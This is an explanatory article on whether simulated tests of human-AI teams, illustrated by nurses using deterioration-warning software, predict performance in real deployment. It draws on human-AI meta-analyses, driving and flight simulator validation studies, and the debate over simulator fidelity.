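# Do simulated tests of human-AI teams predict behaviour in real deployment?

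## Human-AI teams and the ways they are tested

A human-AI team is one or more people who do a task with the output of an AI system, usually with a person making the final decision. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside software that marks suspicious areas, a judge who sees a computed risk score before a bail hearing, and a programmer who accepts or rejects suggested code. Developers or buyers often run a simulated test before such a system is deployed. In the test, people, or programs standing in for them, do the task on prepared cases without real consequences. Deployment is the use of the system in ordinary work, where the cases and consequences are real. A hospital that adopts a system based on a simulated test assumes that its staff will use the software roughly as the test participants did.

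Researchers disagree about how strictly to define a "team". Stricter definitions require the AI to act as a team member, with complementary abilities, roles that adapt and a shared understanding of the task. Hughes and Habli (2026) point out in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* that such definitions give researchers no clear way to tell a teammate from a tool. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider wrote of the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart described it as a means of extending a person's abilities.

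Most experiments test simpler teams than the definitions describe. Of the 54 experimental studies that Hughes and Habli surveyed, 34 paired one person with one AI, and in 18 the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. Whether the software is called a "tool" or a "teammate" matters little for predicting behaviour, because the outcome depends on what the software produces and what the person does with it.

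### A nurse and a warning

A nurse on a hospital ward may work with software that reads each patient's electronic record and computes the risk of clinical deterioration, a sudden worsening that raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. Clinical deterioration affects about 2% of hospital inpatients in the United States, according to *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*. When a patient's risk passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to the nurse's phone. The nurse can go to the bedside, call a doctor, or carry on with other work.

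Hospitals already work this way, though they divide the work differently. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes a team of nurses with critical-care training at Yale New Haven Hospital who receive the alerts on mobile phones, check the record, examine the patient if necessary and then work with the ward's staff. In 21 hospitals in Northern California, Kaiser Permanente runs a warning system built on 99 variables. A remote team of nurses provides the continuous monitoring, according to *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*. A test with ward nurses would be weak evidence about the remote team, whose members cannot walk over and look at the patient.

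The nurse also has information that the software lacks. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of the shift and again whenever it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, these scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A model that uses only the objective data in the record may miss what the nurses noticed. So nurses are sometimes right to overrule the software, and a good test has to distinguish those cases from the ones where they are wrong.

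### Why testing the AI alone is not enough

Reliance means acting on the AI's output. Over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong, as when the software shows a low risk and the nurse skips a patient who looks unwell. Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, as when the nurse dismisses a correct alert after a night of false ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. Over-reliance can also occur when a nurse checks carefully but reaches the same wrong answer as the software.

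A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the person. Take a decision with two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of its right advice that the person follows, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. Then:

team accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

If an AI is right in 90% of cases, a nurse who follows 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice will be correct in 77% of cases, well below the AI alone. A colleague using the same AI who follows 98% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice will be correct in about 95%, which is better than the AI alone. A test of the AI by itself measures its accuracy but not how often people follow its right and wrong advice.

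### Kinds of test

Tests differ in which parts of the real situation they keep. The table runs roughly from the least to the most like ordinary work.

| Test | Cases | People | AI | Consequences | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone on a benchmark | Past or invented | None | Real | None | One run |
| Simulated users | Written | A language model plays the person | Real | None | One conversation |
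| Vignettes with crowd workers | Written or simplified | Real, but rarely from the profession | Real or imitated | At most a small payment | Usually one session |
| Reader study | Real images from past patients | Professionals | Usually real | None for patients | One or a few sessions |
| Full simulator | Staged, but responsive | Professionals or trainees | Real or imitated | None outside the exercise | Minutes to hours |
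| Silent trial | Live | Staff at work, who do not see the output | Real | Real, but the AI cannot affect them | Weeks or months |
| Live pilot | Live | Staff at work | Real | Real | A limited period |

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers. To benchmark the nurse's software, the developers would run it on old records and count how many patients it would have flagged before they deteriorated. Nobody receives alerts during this test, so it doesn't measure whether staff would act on them. Much of the published evidence on these systems is retrospective in this way. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review that found 14 systems in clinical use. Twelve had retrospective analyses, but only one had a report of its accuracy after it went live.

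A simulated user is a language model that stands in for the person. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* used GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, who had to assess the symptoms in a written case with help from a second AI system, the one being tested. GPT-4o was instructed to use lay terms, keep its messages short and invent no new symptoms. In such a conversation, another program produces every reaction to the tested system's advice.

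Vignette studies ask real people to judge written cases. A crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks online, might read a few lines about an elderly patient with a fast pulse, see a risk score, and choose whether to call a doctor. The cases are often the weak point. Medical professionals write many of them, and *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that the sets they write are usually too small to cover the range of real patients. Drawing real cases at random covers a wider range, but it can leave out rare, dangerous conditions.

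Sometimes the AI is simulated too. Researchers may write its outputs in advance, which lets them decide exactly when it errs and makes over-reliance easier to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers a sample in which about a third of the studies of reliance used a simulated AI. But scripted errors are limited to those the researchers thought of, and a working system's errors may be easier or harder for a user, such as a nurse, to notice.

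Vignette studies can also use professionals as participants, and their results do not always agree. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two randomised trials with physicians. In one, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, 92 physicians judged how to manage patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points while adding about two minutes per case. The results may differ because of the tasks, the scoring or the way the physicians used the model. The extra two minutes per case might also matter more in a busy clinic than in a study.

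In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of medical images, often both with and without AI. The organisers choose the mix of cases. The images come from real patients, but the readings do not affect those patients' treatment.

Full simulators add events that respond to what participants do. A nurse might care for a mannequin whose blood pressure keeps falling until someone treats it, or speak with an actor. Medical schools have long coached actors to present like real patients from set scenarios, as *AI-simulated clinical consultations* explains. Simulators can also stage events that staff rarely meet in ordinary work, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) stresses as an advantage for training. How closely a simulator has to resemble the real setting has long been disputed.

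The last two kinds of test take place in the hospital. In a silent trial, the software processes live patient data, but the staff making decisions don't see its output. In a live pilot, staff on a few wards see the alerts and act on them for a limited period, which affects patients' care. A pilot is the closest test to deployment, though the staff usually know they are in a trial.

The table does not rank the tests by how much they reveal about the team. A silent trial has real patients and real staff, but it gives no information about reliance because the nurses never see an alert. A vignette experiment does measure reliance, but it uses artificial cases and participants who are not the staff who would work with the system.

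### What the experiments have found

The largest body of evidence on human-AI teams comes from vignette experiments and similar designs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled this evidence in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, of the AI alone, and of the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

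They tested for augmentation, which means that the human-AI combination outperforms the human alone, and for synergy, which is harder to reach because the combination must outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. They measured both with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

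On average, the human-AI combinations beat people alone by a medium-to-large margin (*g* = 0.64). But on the measures the researchers chose, the combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average covers very different results. When the person was better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination tended to fall short of it (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both of the following tasks:

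| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. In the hotel task, participants were barely better than chance, and their interventions made the result worse. The explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. It would matter a great deal for a hospital, because an experienced nurse may be able to judge when to trust the AI in cases where a crowd worker cannot.

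Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative systems, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations again did worse than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone (*g* = −0.35).

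### Where the experiments took place

All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues came from artificial laboratory or online settings, and each involved a single task at a time, according to a 2025 preprint by Berger, Burton and colleagues. The finding comes from their re-analysis of all 74 papers, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). Vaccaro and colleagues did not record whether each experiment took place in a laboratory or a workplace, although they warned that the arrangements they studied might not represent practical use outside the laboratory.

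The rule for including studies probably explains part of this. An experiment had to measure the AI alone, and few hospitals would let software run a ward unaided for that purpose. But surveys with other rules also found few studies of real use. *SPHERE* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate human-AI systems, found only two papers that had deployed the system and studied how people behaved when using it. Of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli surveyed, 29 used an experimental or simulated set-up, 17 a commercial game and 6 a purpose-built game or platform. The remaining two took place in educational settings, such as students' coursework.

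The typical experiment in the meta-analysis was also short. Berger and colleagues found that participants typically had one session with no practice, saw a median of 30 cases, and weren't told whether their answers were right. A ward nurse sees alerts from the same software for months, often learns what happened to the patient, and has several other patients to look after at the same time.

These differences could make real teams perform better or worse than the experiments suggest. Feedback may improve their performance. Among studies in which the AI explained its output, Berger and colleagues found that human-AI teams tended to perform better than the better partner working alone when participants also received feedback (*g* = 0.30, though the interval includes zero), and clearly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.31). No study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so another difference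 between the studies could explain the result. Interruptions and fatigue could make real teams perform worse, and experiments with one task at a time cannot detect that.

It is also unclear how much the choice of participants affects the results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments with crowd workers, according to the supplement to its preprint. Participant type made no significant difference in that analysis, but it did in the 2026 update, where crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants. If that holds, tests with crowd workers will tend to understate how much the same software helps users such as nurses.

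To find out which of these effects prevails, researchers need to measure similar teams in both simulation and deployment. They also need to decide what should match: the scores themselves, the difference the AI makes, or the ranking of people and systems.

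## What it means for a test to predict

A simulated test can be used to predict how well a team will perform in deployment, whether the software will help, or which of several systems to buy. Evidence that a test predicts one of these can be weak evidence that it predicts the others. Suppose that ward nurses with a new warning system take the right action for 90% of patients in a simulated test, and for 80% once the hospital has deployed the system. The test overestimated their performance by ten percentage points, but its results may still have correctly indicated whether the software helps or which system to buy.

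### Three kinds of validity

Let *T* be the average score in a test and *D* the average score in deployment. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two things the hospital wants to compare, such as nurses with the software and nurses without it.

| Kind | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute validity | *T*₁ ≈ *D*₁ and *T*₂ ≈ *D*₂ | The test gives the same numbers as deployment |
| Relative validity | *T*₁ − *T*₂ ≈ *D*₁ − *D*₂ | The test gives the same direction, and roughly the same size, of difference between two conditions |
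| Rank validity | If *T*₁ > *T*₂, then *D*₁ > *D*₂ | People or systems that score higher in the test also score higher in deployment |

Researchers usually summarise rank validity with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls perfectly in step as the other rises.

A test with absolute validity in both conditions also has relative validity, because if both numbers are right, so is the difference between them. The reverse doesn't hold. Let *b* be the amount by which the test overstates a score, so that *T* = *D* + *b*. Then:

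*T*₁ − *T*₂ = (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

If a test overstates two systems' scores by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. The test ranks the systems in the wrong order only when its errors favour the worse system by more than the real gap, which happens most easily when that gap is small.

A test that predicts one quantity correctly may still get others wrong. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, point out that people may behave alike in the laboratory and the field at baseline but respond differently to a change. A test may therefore correctly predict how well nurses perform without the software but not how much the software improves their performance. A test could also measure the average benefit to nurses accurately but rank the individual nurses in the wrong order.

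### An invented example

A hospital tries out three warning systems, A, B and C, and records how often nurses take the right action. The figures in this table are made up.

| | Test | Deployment, first version | Deployment, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | 68% |
| System A | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| System B | 86% | 76% | 76% |
| System C | 82% | 72% | 72% |

In the first version, the test overstates every score by ten points, so absolute validity fails. This matters if the hospital requires at least 85%, because A and B pass in the test but no system reaches 85% on the ward. The comparisons all still hold. In both settings, A is the best system and adds 12 points.

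In the second version, A sends far more false alerts than the others. The nurses check every alert during a one-hour test, but after some months on the ward they start dismissing A's alerts, including the correct ones. The test therefore overstates A by 20 points and the others by 10. A ranks first of the three systems in the test but last on the ward, so a hospital that bought the highest scorer would get the worst system. A still beats having no AI, but by 2 points rather than the 12 measured in the test.

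### Evidence from driving simulators

The distinction between absolute and relative validity comes from research on driving simulators. *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (Blaauw, 1982) compared how experienced and inexperienced drivers drove on a straight road in a fixed-base simulator, whose cabin does not move, and in a real car fitted with measuring equipment. The simulator had good absolute and relative validity for control of speed and distance along the road, but only relative validity for control of the car's position in its lane. Blaauw attributed this difference to drivers being unable to feel the car drift sideways in the simulator. The simulator also separated experienced from inexperienced drivers more sharply than the real car did, so a difference between groups can look clearer in a test than in the field.

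A simulator can therefore be valid for one measure and not for another. Its validity can also depend on how engineers set it up. In *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, a progress report on the same institute's simulator, Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp found that lane control in the simulator differed from lane control in real driving in both relative and absolute terms. They recommended making the simulator's dynamics more like the car's.

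Driving simulators have a mixed record across the wider literature. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) examined 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on the road. In about half of them the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in a third its results were not valid. Absolute validity seems to be the rarer of the two. Only six of the 33 studies in an earlier review by Mullen and colleagues showed it, according to *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (Groeger and Murphy, 2020). Even those six need some caution, because researchers usually claim absolute validity when they find no statistically reliable difference between simulator and road, and a study with few drivers can miss a real difference.

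Groeger and Murphy also tested something close to rank validity. Thirty licensed drivers each drove for about half an hour on real roads, in a simulator built around a full-sized car, and in a three-screen desktop simulator. Both simulators presented the same seven tasks, such as following a car, changing lanes and reacting to a pedestrian. On the road, an experienced assessor recorded errors using the rules of the Irish driving test.

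Agreement between two tests is poor evidence that either predicts real performance. Drivers' overall scores in the two simulators had a correlation of 0.63, and average performance on the seven tasks did not differ reliably between them. But the overall scores had almost no relation to errors on the road, with correlations of 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-sized one. Drivers who would have failed the road test did no worse than the others in either simulator.

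Part of the explanation may be that the simulators recorded speed, steering and reaction times, while the assessor judged faults such as poor observation or misuse of mirrors. Groeger and Murphy also found that performance on one driving task only weakly predicted performance on another, and concluded that driving consists of many largely separate skills. If nursing is similar, a nurse who handles one type of alert well in a test may not handle another type well on the ward.

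A test can rank people correctly (rank validity) even when it gets the levels wrong. Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, found that people felt less sick in a simulator than in a car, but those who felt worse in one also tended to feel worse in the other (a correlation of 0.57). The study measured the same thing in both settings, which probably helped.

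The results also depend on what researchers choose as the real outcome. Caffò, Tinella and colleagues (2020), in *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, examined 36 reviews that compared simulators with on-road tests. Twenty-two reported that simulator performance was associated with on-road performance or predicted it, seven reported no such relation, and seven had mixed results. But an on-road drive with an assessor in the passenger seat is still a test, and neither it nor a simulator seems to predict later accidents. Similarly, a hospital could check a simulated test against the share of alerts that nurses answer or the number of patients harmed.

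Groeger and Murphy's drivers controlled the car themselves. Supervising an automated car is closer to working in a human-AI team, and researchers can compare simulator and road in the same way. Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Research Into Human Factors Issues*, collected ratings from 20 participants in a study of automated driving on the road and in a simulator. To predict reliance, researchers would also need to measure when drivers take back control. If drivers always took back control one second sooner in the simulator than on the road, an engineer could still use the simulator to choose between two warning sounds. But using it to decide how many seconds of warning a car must give would leave drivers too little time.

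### Laboratory and field effects in psychology

In 1999, the psychologists Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared laboratory and field effects across 38 research topics, using 21 meta-analyses. They found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Gregory Mitchell repeated the analysis in 2012 with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that he found a correlation of 0.71 between laboratory and field effects, close to the 1999 figure.

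The agreement varied a great deal between subfields. The correlation was highest in industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work, at 0.89 across 72 comparisons. In social psychology it was 0.53 across 80. The higher figure may be too optimistic for human-AI teams, even though they work in organisations. Jarrett notes that, within the study of work, laboratory research on performance evaluations carried over less well than research on other topics. Evaluating someone's performance is a judgement about a case, as many AI-assisted decisions are.

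In 30 of the 217 comparisons (14%), the effect ran in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field. Only two of 71 effects reversed direction in occupational psychology, while a reversal was nearly ten times as likely in social psychology (Fradera, 2012, *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*). One likely reason is that social psychologists report more small effects, which a small shift can reverse. By the same reasoning, a simulated test that shows a large benefit from an AI system is better evidence that the system will help at all than a test that shows a small benefit.

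These correlations are less reassuring than they look. They were calculated from averages over several studies, and averaging cancels out much of the chance variation. A hospital usually has one test of one system, and a single result will predict less well. The correlations also don't measure whether effects are the same size in the laboratory and the field. If every effect were exactly twice as large in the laboratory, the correlation would still be 1.

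*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) is an extreme example. It reports five social science experiments run on real people and on language models imitating them. The simulated effects were typically five to eight times too large, depending on what information the models received about each person. Yet for most types of simulation, the effects correlated between 0.91 and 0.94 with the human ones. These correlations come from only five experiments, and they were high despite a failure in one of them, where the human participants showed no significant effect but two types of simulation showed a positive effect and another showed a negative one.

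### Published comparisons are a selected sample

Researchers choose which laboratory results to try in the field, and they and journal editors choose which comparisons to publish, so the available pairs of studies are not a random sample. Coppock and Green examined this problem in experiments from economics and political science, on subjects such as bribery, charitable giving and political advertising. From about 80 articles, they kept 12 pairs of studies designed to compare laboratory and field results. The rank correlation between the laboratory and field effects, which is computed from their order and not their sizes, was 0.73.

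They then used invented numbers to show how far selection could distort such a figure. Across eight imaginary pairs of experiments, the correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.14. Leaving out two pairs whose results disagreed raised it to 0.76. A reader who saw only the remaining six pairs would conclude that the laboratory predicts the field well.

Selection could also work in the other direction, because a striking failure to replicate is easy to publish. Coppock and Green did not say which tendency is stronger, but they recommended that researchers register experiments in advance and report all the results. Missing pairs are a concern for AI systems too, because a developer whose product did well in a test and badly in a hospital has little commercial incentive to publish the comparison.

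### How noise weakens a correlation

Selection can make a test look better than it is, whereas measurement noise tends to make it look worse. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences and not chance. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no noise. The effect on a correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of field measure)

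The formula assumes that chance errors in the test are unrelated to chance errors in the field. Such errors widen the spread of each set of scores but do not make the two sets rise or fall together. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads, so these errors make it smaller.

Suppose the true correlation between nurses' skill in a test and on the ward is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.7 for the test and 0.5 for the ward measure. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.35. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for a field measure, because each nurse meets few patients who deteriorate. A nurse who catches 80% of these patients in the long run and meets ten in a year will usually catch between six and ten, depending on chance. Unreliable measurement also lowers the correlations between radiologists' test scores and their clinical results.

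Researchers can also run the formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. In Coppock and Green's data, the ordinary correlation between the sizes of laboratory and field effects was 0.64, and the reliabilities were 0.78 and 0.82. Dividing 0.64 by √(0.78 × 0.82) gives an estimate of 0.80. This calculation doesn't correct for selection, and the estimate will be too high if the researchers have underestimated the reliabilities.

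Measurement noise does not fully explain Groeger and Murphy's result. The road assessment had an internal consistency of 0.74, and the correlation of 0.63 between the two simulators can serve as a rough estimate of the simulator score's reliability. With those values, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.41, well above the 0.05 and 0.11 they observed. But with only thirty drivers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.26 to 0.45, so a moderate relation remains possible.

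For a hospital, noise in the test is a worse problem than noise in the field measure. Noise in the test leads to wrong choices, because the hospital has to act on the scores it has, while noise in the field measure only makes it harder to see how well the test works. In the example with the nurses, the noisy test score correlates 0.6 × √0.7, or about 0.50, with the nurses' true skill on the ward, and this is the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the test.

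### Which decisions need which kind

A test needs absolute validity when a decision depends on the number itself, for example when a hospital has to judge whether a team meets a minimum safety standard, work out how many nurses it needs to answer the alerts, or estimate how many patients the team will miss in a year. This is the hardest kind of validity to achieve. Analysts can sometimes correct part of the error by reweighting the test results to match the mix of cases on the ward, but they can't correct the part that comes from people behaving differently on the ward than in the test.

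Relative validity is enough for deciding whether to introduce a system, or which of two ways of displaying its alerts to use. How exact the test must be depends on the cost. If two displays cost the same, the hospital needs to know only which works better, but if the software must produce a gain of five points to justify its price, the hospital also needs to know the size of the gain. In the second version of the invented example, a hospital that relied on the test would have paid for the software expecting a gain of 12 points, when the actual gain was two.

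Choosing among several suppliers requires a test with rank validity for systems, and deciding which nurses need more training before they use the software requires one with rank validity for people. Evidence for one kind of validity is not evidence for the other, so a test that reliably identifies the best software may be useless for identifying the nurses who need training.

Developers most often have evidence that, in a simulated test, the team with the AI did better than the team without it. If the test has relative validity, this result is a good reason to introduce the AI, but it does not justify telling a regulator that the team will catch 90% of deteriorating patients.

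## Physical and functional fidelity

The obvious way to make a simulated test predict deployment is to make it more realistic. A mock ward with beds, monitors and ringing phones seems a better place to try out a warning system than a list of cases on a laptop, but it costs far more. People who train pilots, soldiers and doctors have argued since the 1950s about whether such realism is worth the cost, and most research on realism in simulation comes from that debate.

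### What the terms mean

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation looks, sounds and feels like the real setting. Functional fidelity is how closely it reproduces the information, actions, timing and responses that the task depends on. A cockpit replica with every switch in place but instruments that don't work has high physical fidelity and almost no functional fidelity. A desktop computer with a cheap joystick has low physical fidelity, but its functional fidelity is high if the software makes altitude and airspeed respond as they would in the aircraft.

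Simulator designers often copy some parts of the real machine and leave out others. *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices* (Stewart, Johnson and Howse, 2008), a US Army Research Institute review, describes a trainer in which several pilots practised air combat together. US Air Force researchers reproduced the visual display, aircraft software, throttle and stick in detail, but left out the rudder pedals, landing gear, flaps and various switches because the pilots did not need them for the mission.

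Researchers use "functional fidelity" in two ways. In *From Gaming to Training*, Alexander, Brunyé and colleagues (2005) say a simulator has functional fidelity if it reacts to the trainee as the real equipment would. Korteling and colleagues (1997) instead say it has functional fidelity if trainees behave there as they do on the real system.

Critics of realism often claim that functional fidelity ensures transfer of training (people's ability to use in the real setting what they learned in the simulator). That claim could be false if functional fidelity is defined in terms of the machine, but it is nearly true by definition if functional fidelity is defined in terms of the person, because people who already behave in the simulator as they do in the aircraft are practising the right behaviour.

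Defining a test's fidelity by the behaviour it produces has the same problem. If nurses behave in a test as they do on the ward, the test will predict their behaviour there, but this only restates absolute validity, and a hospital cannot confirm it without data from the ward. Defining fidelity by the machine is more useful to a designer, who can list in advance what the real task shows the nurse, what the nurse can do about it, how fast events happen and what follows from each action.

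Gerathewohl (1969), in *Fidelity of simulation and transfer of training*, reviewed flight simulators for the US Federal Aviation Administration. He concluded that fidelity depends on psychological, physiological and operational realism, not on physical similarity. He also reported that transfer of training closely follows the degree of fidelity. Critics of expensive replicas can use the first conclusion, but the second adds little to their case, because full psychological realism means that pilots already respond in the simulator as they do in flight.

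### The argument for physical realism

At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that practice at one task helps with another only if the two share elements. His theory gives designers a reason to copy as much of the real task as they can, because leaving out any element is a risk when nobody knows which ones matter.

Regulators have reasoned similarly. When Zaal, Schroeder and Chung wrote *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, the FAA had approved roughly 800 training devices, about 80% of which could move in all six directions (three of travel and three of rotation). Zaal and colleagues attribute this partly to pilots' preferences and partly to caution, since so many combinations of cues are possible that regulators try to make the simulator as realistic as they can.

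But Thorndike's theory supports physical realism only if the shared elements are physical. Later psychologists argued that transfer depends on the underlying structure of the two tasks. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a pilot who learns a flight pattern in a Cessna and can then fly it in a Saab, because the procedure is the same in both. By that reasoning, a list of cases on a laptop might or might not share the important elements with a nurse's decision on the ward, and we could not tell which from the laptop's appearance.

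### The argument against it

The psychologist Robert Miller suggested in 1954 that each further step towards realism costs more and adds less to transfer of training. Critics of realism cite him for these diminishing returns, while Doozandeh and Hedayati (2022), in *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals*, count him among the supporters of high fidelity. Both readings are fair, because on Miller's account more realism still helps even when it is no longer worth the money.

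Stewart and colleagues went further and argued that how instructors use a simulator matters more than how realistic it is. One of their examples, a simulator for teaching B-52 pilots to refuel in the air, had a detailed cockpit, an accurate flight model and a full-motion platform. Students received either five or seven sessions in it, and neither schedule improved their flying much. The researcher then kept the simulator but had each student practise until he could stay connected to the tanker for three minutes without error. With this training, copilots preparing to become aircraft commanders needed 40% fewer flights to reach proficiency.

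Training can also transfer from a simulation that looks nothing like the real setting. In an experiment that Alexander and colleagues describe, cadets of the Israeli Air Force trained on Space Fortress, a computer game in which the player steers a spaceship, fires missiles at a fortress and manages limited resources. They later flew real aircraft significantly better than cadets who had not played it. The researchers chose the game because it requires players to control their attention under a heavy mental load, as flying does.

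Studies of medical training have also found little benefit from higher fidelity. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviews 24 studies that compared high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulators for teaching clinicians to listen to the heart and lungs, perform surgical techniques or manage emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulator were better than no training. High-fidelity simulators were better than low-fidelity ones by only 1% to 2% on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference between them.

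Because of results like these, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* that medical educators replace the word "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and shift their attention from the first to the second. The new terms would at least stop manufacturers from calling a lifelike mannequin "high fidelity" when it responds incorrectly to treatment.

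### Experiments on simulator motion

Moving platforms are among the most expensive ways to make a simulator physically realistic, and researchers have tested them for decades. In a true-transfer experiment, one group of pilots trains with the platform moving and another with it still, and both then fly a real aircraft. Because these experiments are costly and sometimes dangerous, many researchers run quasi-transfer experiments, in which the final test uses a moving simulator instead of a real aircraft.

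De Winter, Dodou and Mulder combined 24 such studies in a meta-analysis. The table gives their main results as reported in *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011). The measure is Cohen's *d*, which is Hedges' *g* without the correction for small samples. Positive numbers mean pilots who trained with motion did better in the final test.

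| Studies | Effect of training with motion (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Aeroplane manoeuvres that the pilot starts | 0.07 |
| Aeroplane tasks with an outside disturbance, such as a gust | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |

Training with motion gave pilots a very large advantage when the final test took place in the same moving simulator, but no reliable advantage in a real aircraft. A researcher who ran only simulator experiments could easily have concluded that motion was essential. These results call for some caution because the studies date back as far as the 1960s, and Bürki-Cohen and colleagues point out that the simulators must have differed greatly in their motion, visual and sound systems.

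People may not notice what a simulator's motion platform is doing. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a 1976 experiment in which researchers randomly reversed the direction of the simulator's banking motion. None of the participants noticed anything odd, even when the researchers asked them directly.

Simulator motion during training may affect later performance. Zaal and colleagues trained 61 non-airline pilots on four difficult tasks, including recovery from a high-altitude stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots trained with no motion, with the motion of a small or a large standard platform, or with the much larger movements of a NASA research simulator. All then repeated the tasks in the NASA simulator with its full motion. The type of motion in training affected at least one objective measure in every task, but some effects were the opposite of those predicted. Zaal and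 colleagues also noted that nobody had yet run a true-transfer experiment with a commercial airliner.

Researchers still use simulators in place of real aircraft. Somerville, Lynar and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation*, measured how well 60 students could fly a simple pattern before training with a virtual reality headset, and how well 46 other students could fly it afterwards. The trained students did much better (*g* = 0.95). But they took the final test on a flat screen with the same software, controls and simulated aircraft, so the experiment does not show how well they would have flown a real one.

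### Putting a number on transfer

Trainers can express a simulator's benefit as the transfer effectiveness ratio, where the "hours needed" are hours of training in the real aircraft:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (hours needed without the simulator − hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Stewart and colleagues give figures for a US Air Force helicopter course. Part of the course took 18 flights before the air force introduced a new training system, and 3 flights and 12 simulator sessions afterwards. If a session lasts as long as a flight, each simulator hour replaced (18 − 3) ÷ 12 = 1.25 flying hours. A simulator hour can replace more than an hour of flying because the student can repeat the difficult part of a task without flying back to the start. With simulator time at about $1,000 an hour and flying time at $3,100, each $1,000 spent on the simulator saved about $3,900 in flying.

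The real ratio was lower, since students on the new course also practised on simpler trainers and the calculation leaves out those hours. Even so, a buyer can sensibly use the ratio to judge realism. A moving platform is worth having if it raises the ratio enough to cover its cost. But a high ratio does not show that students who score well in the simulator will be the better pilots.

### When physical realism helps

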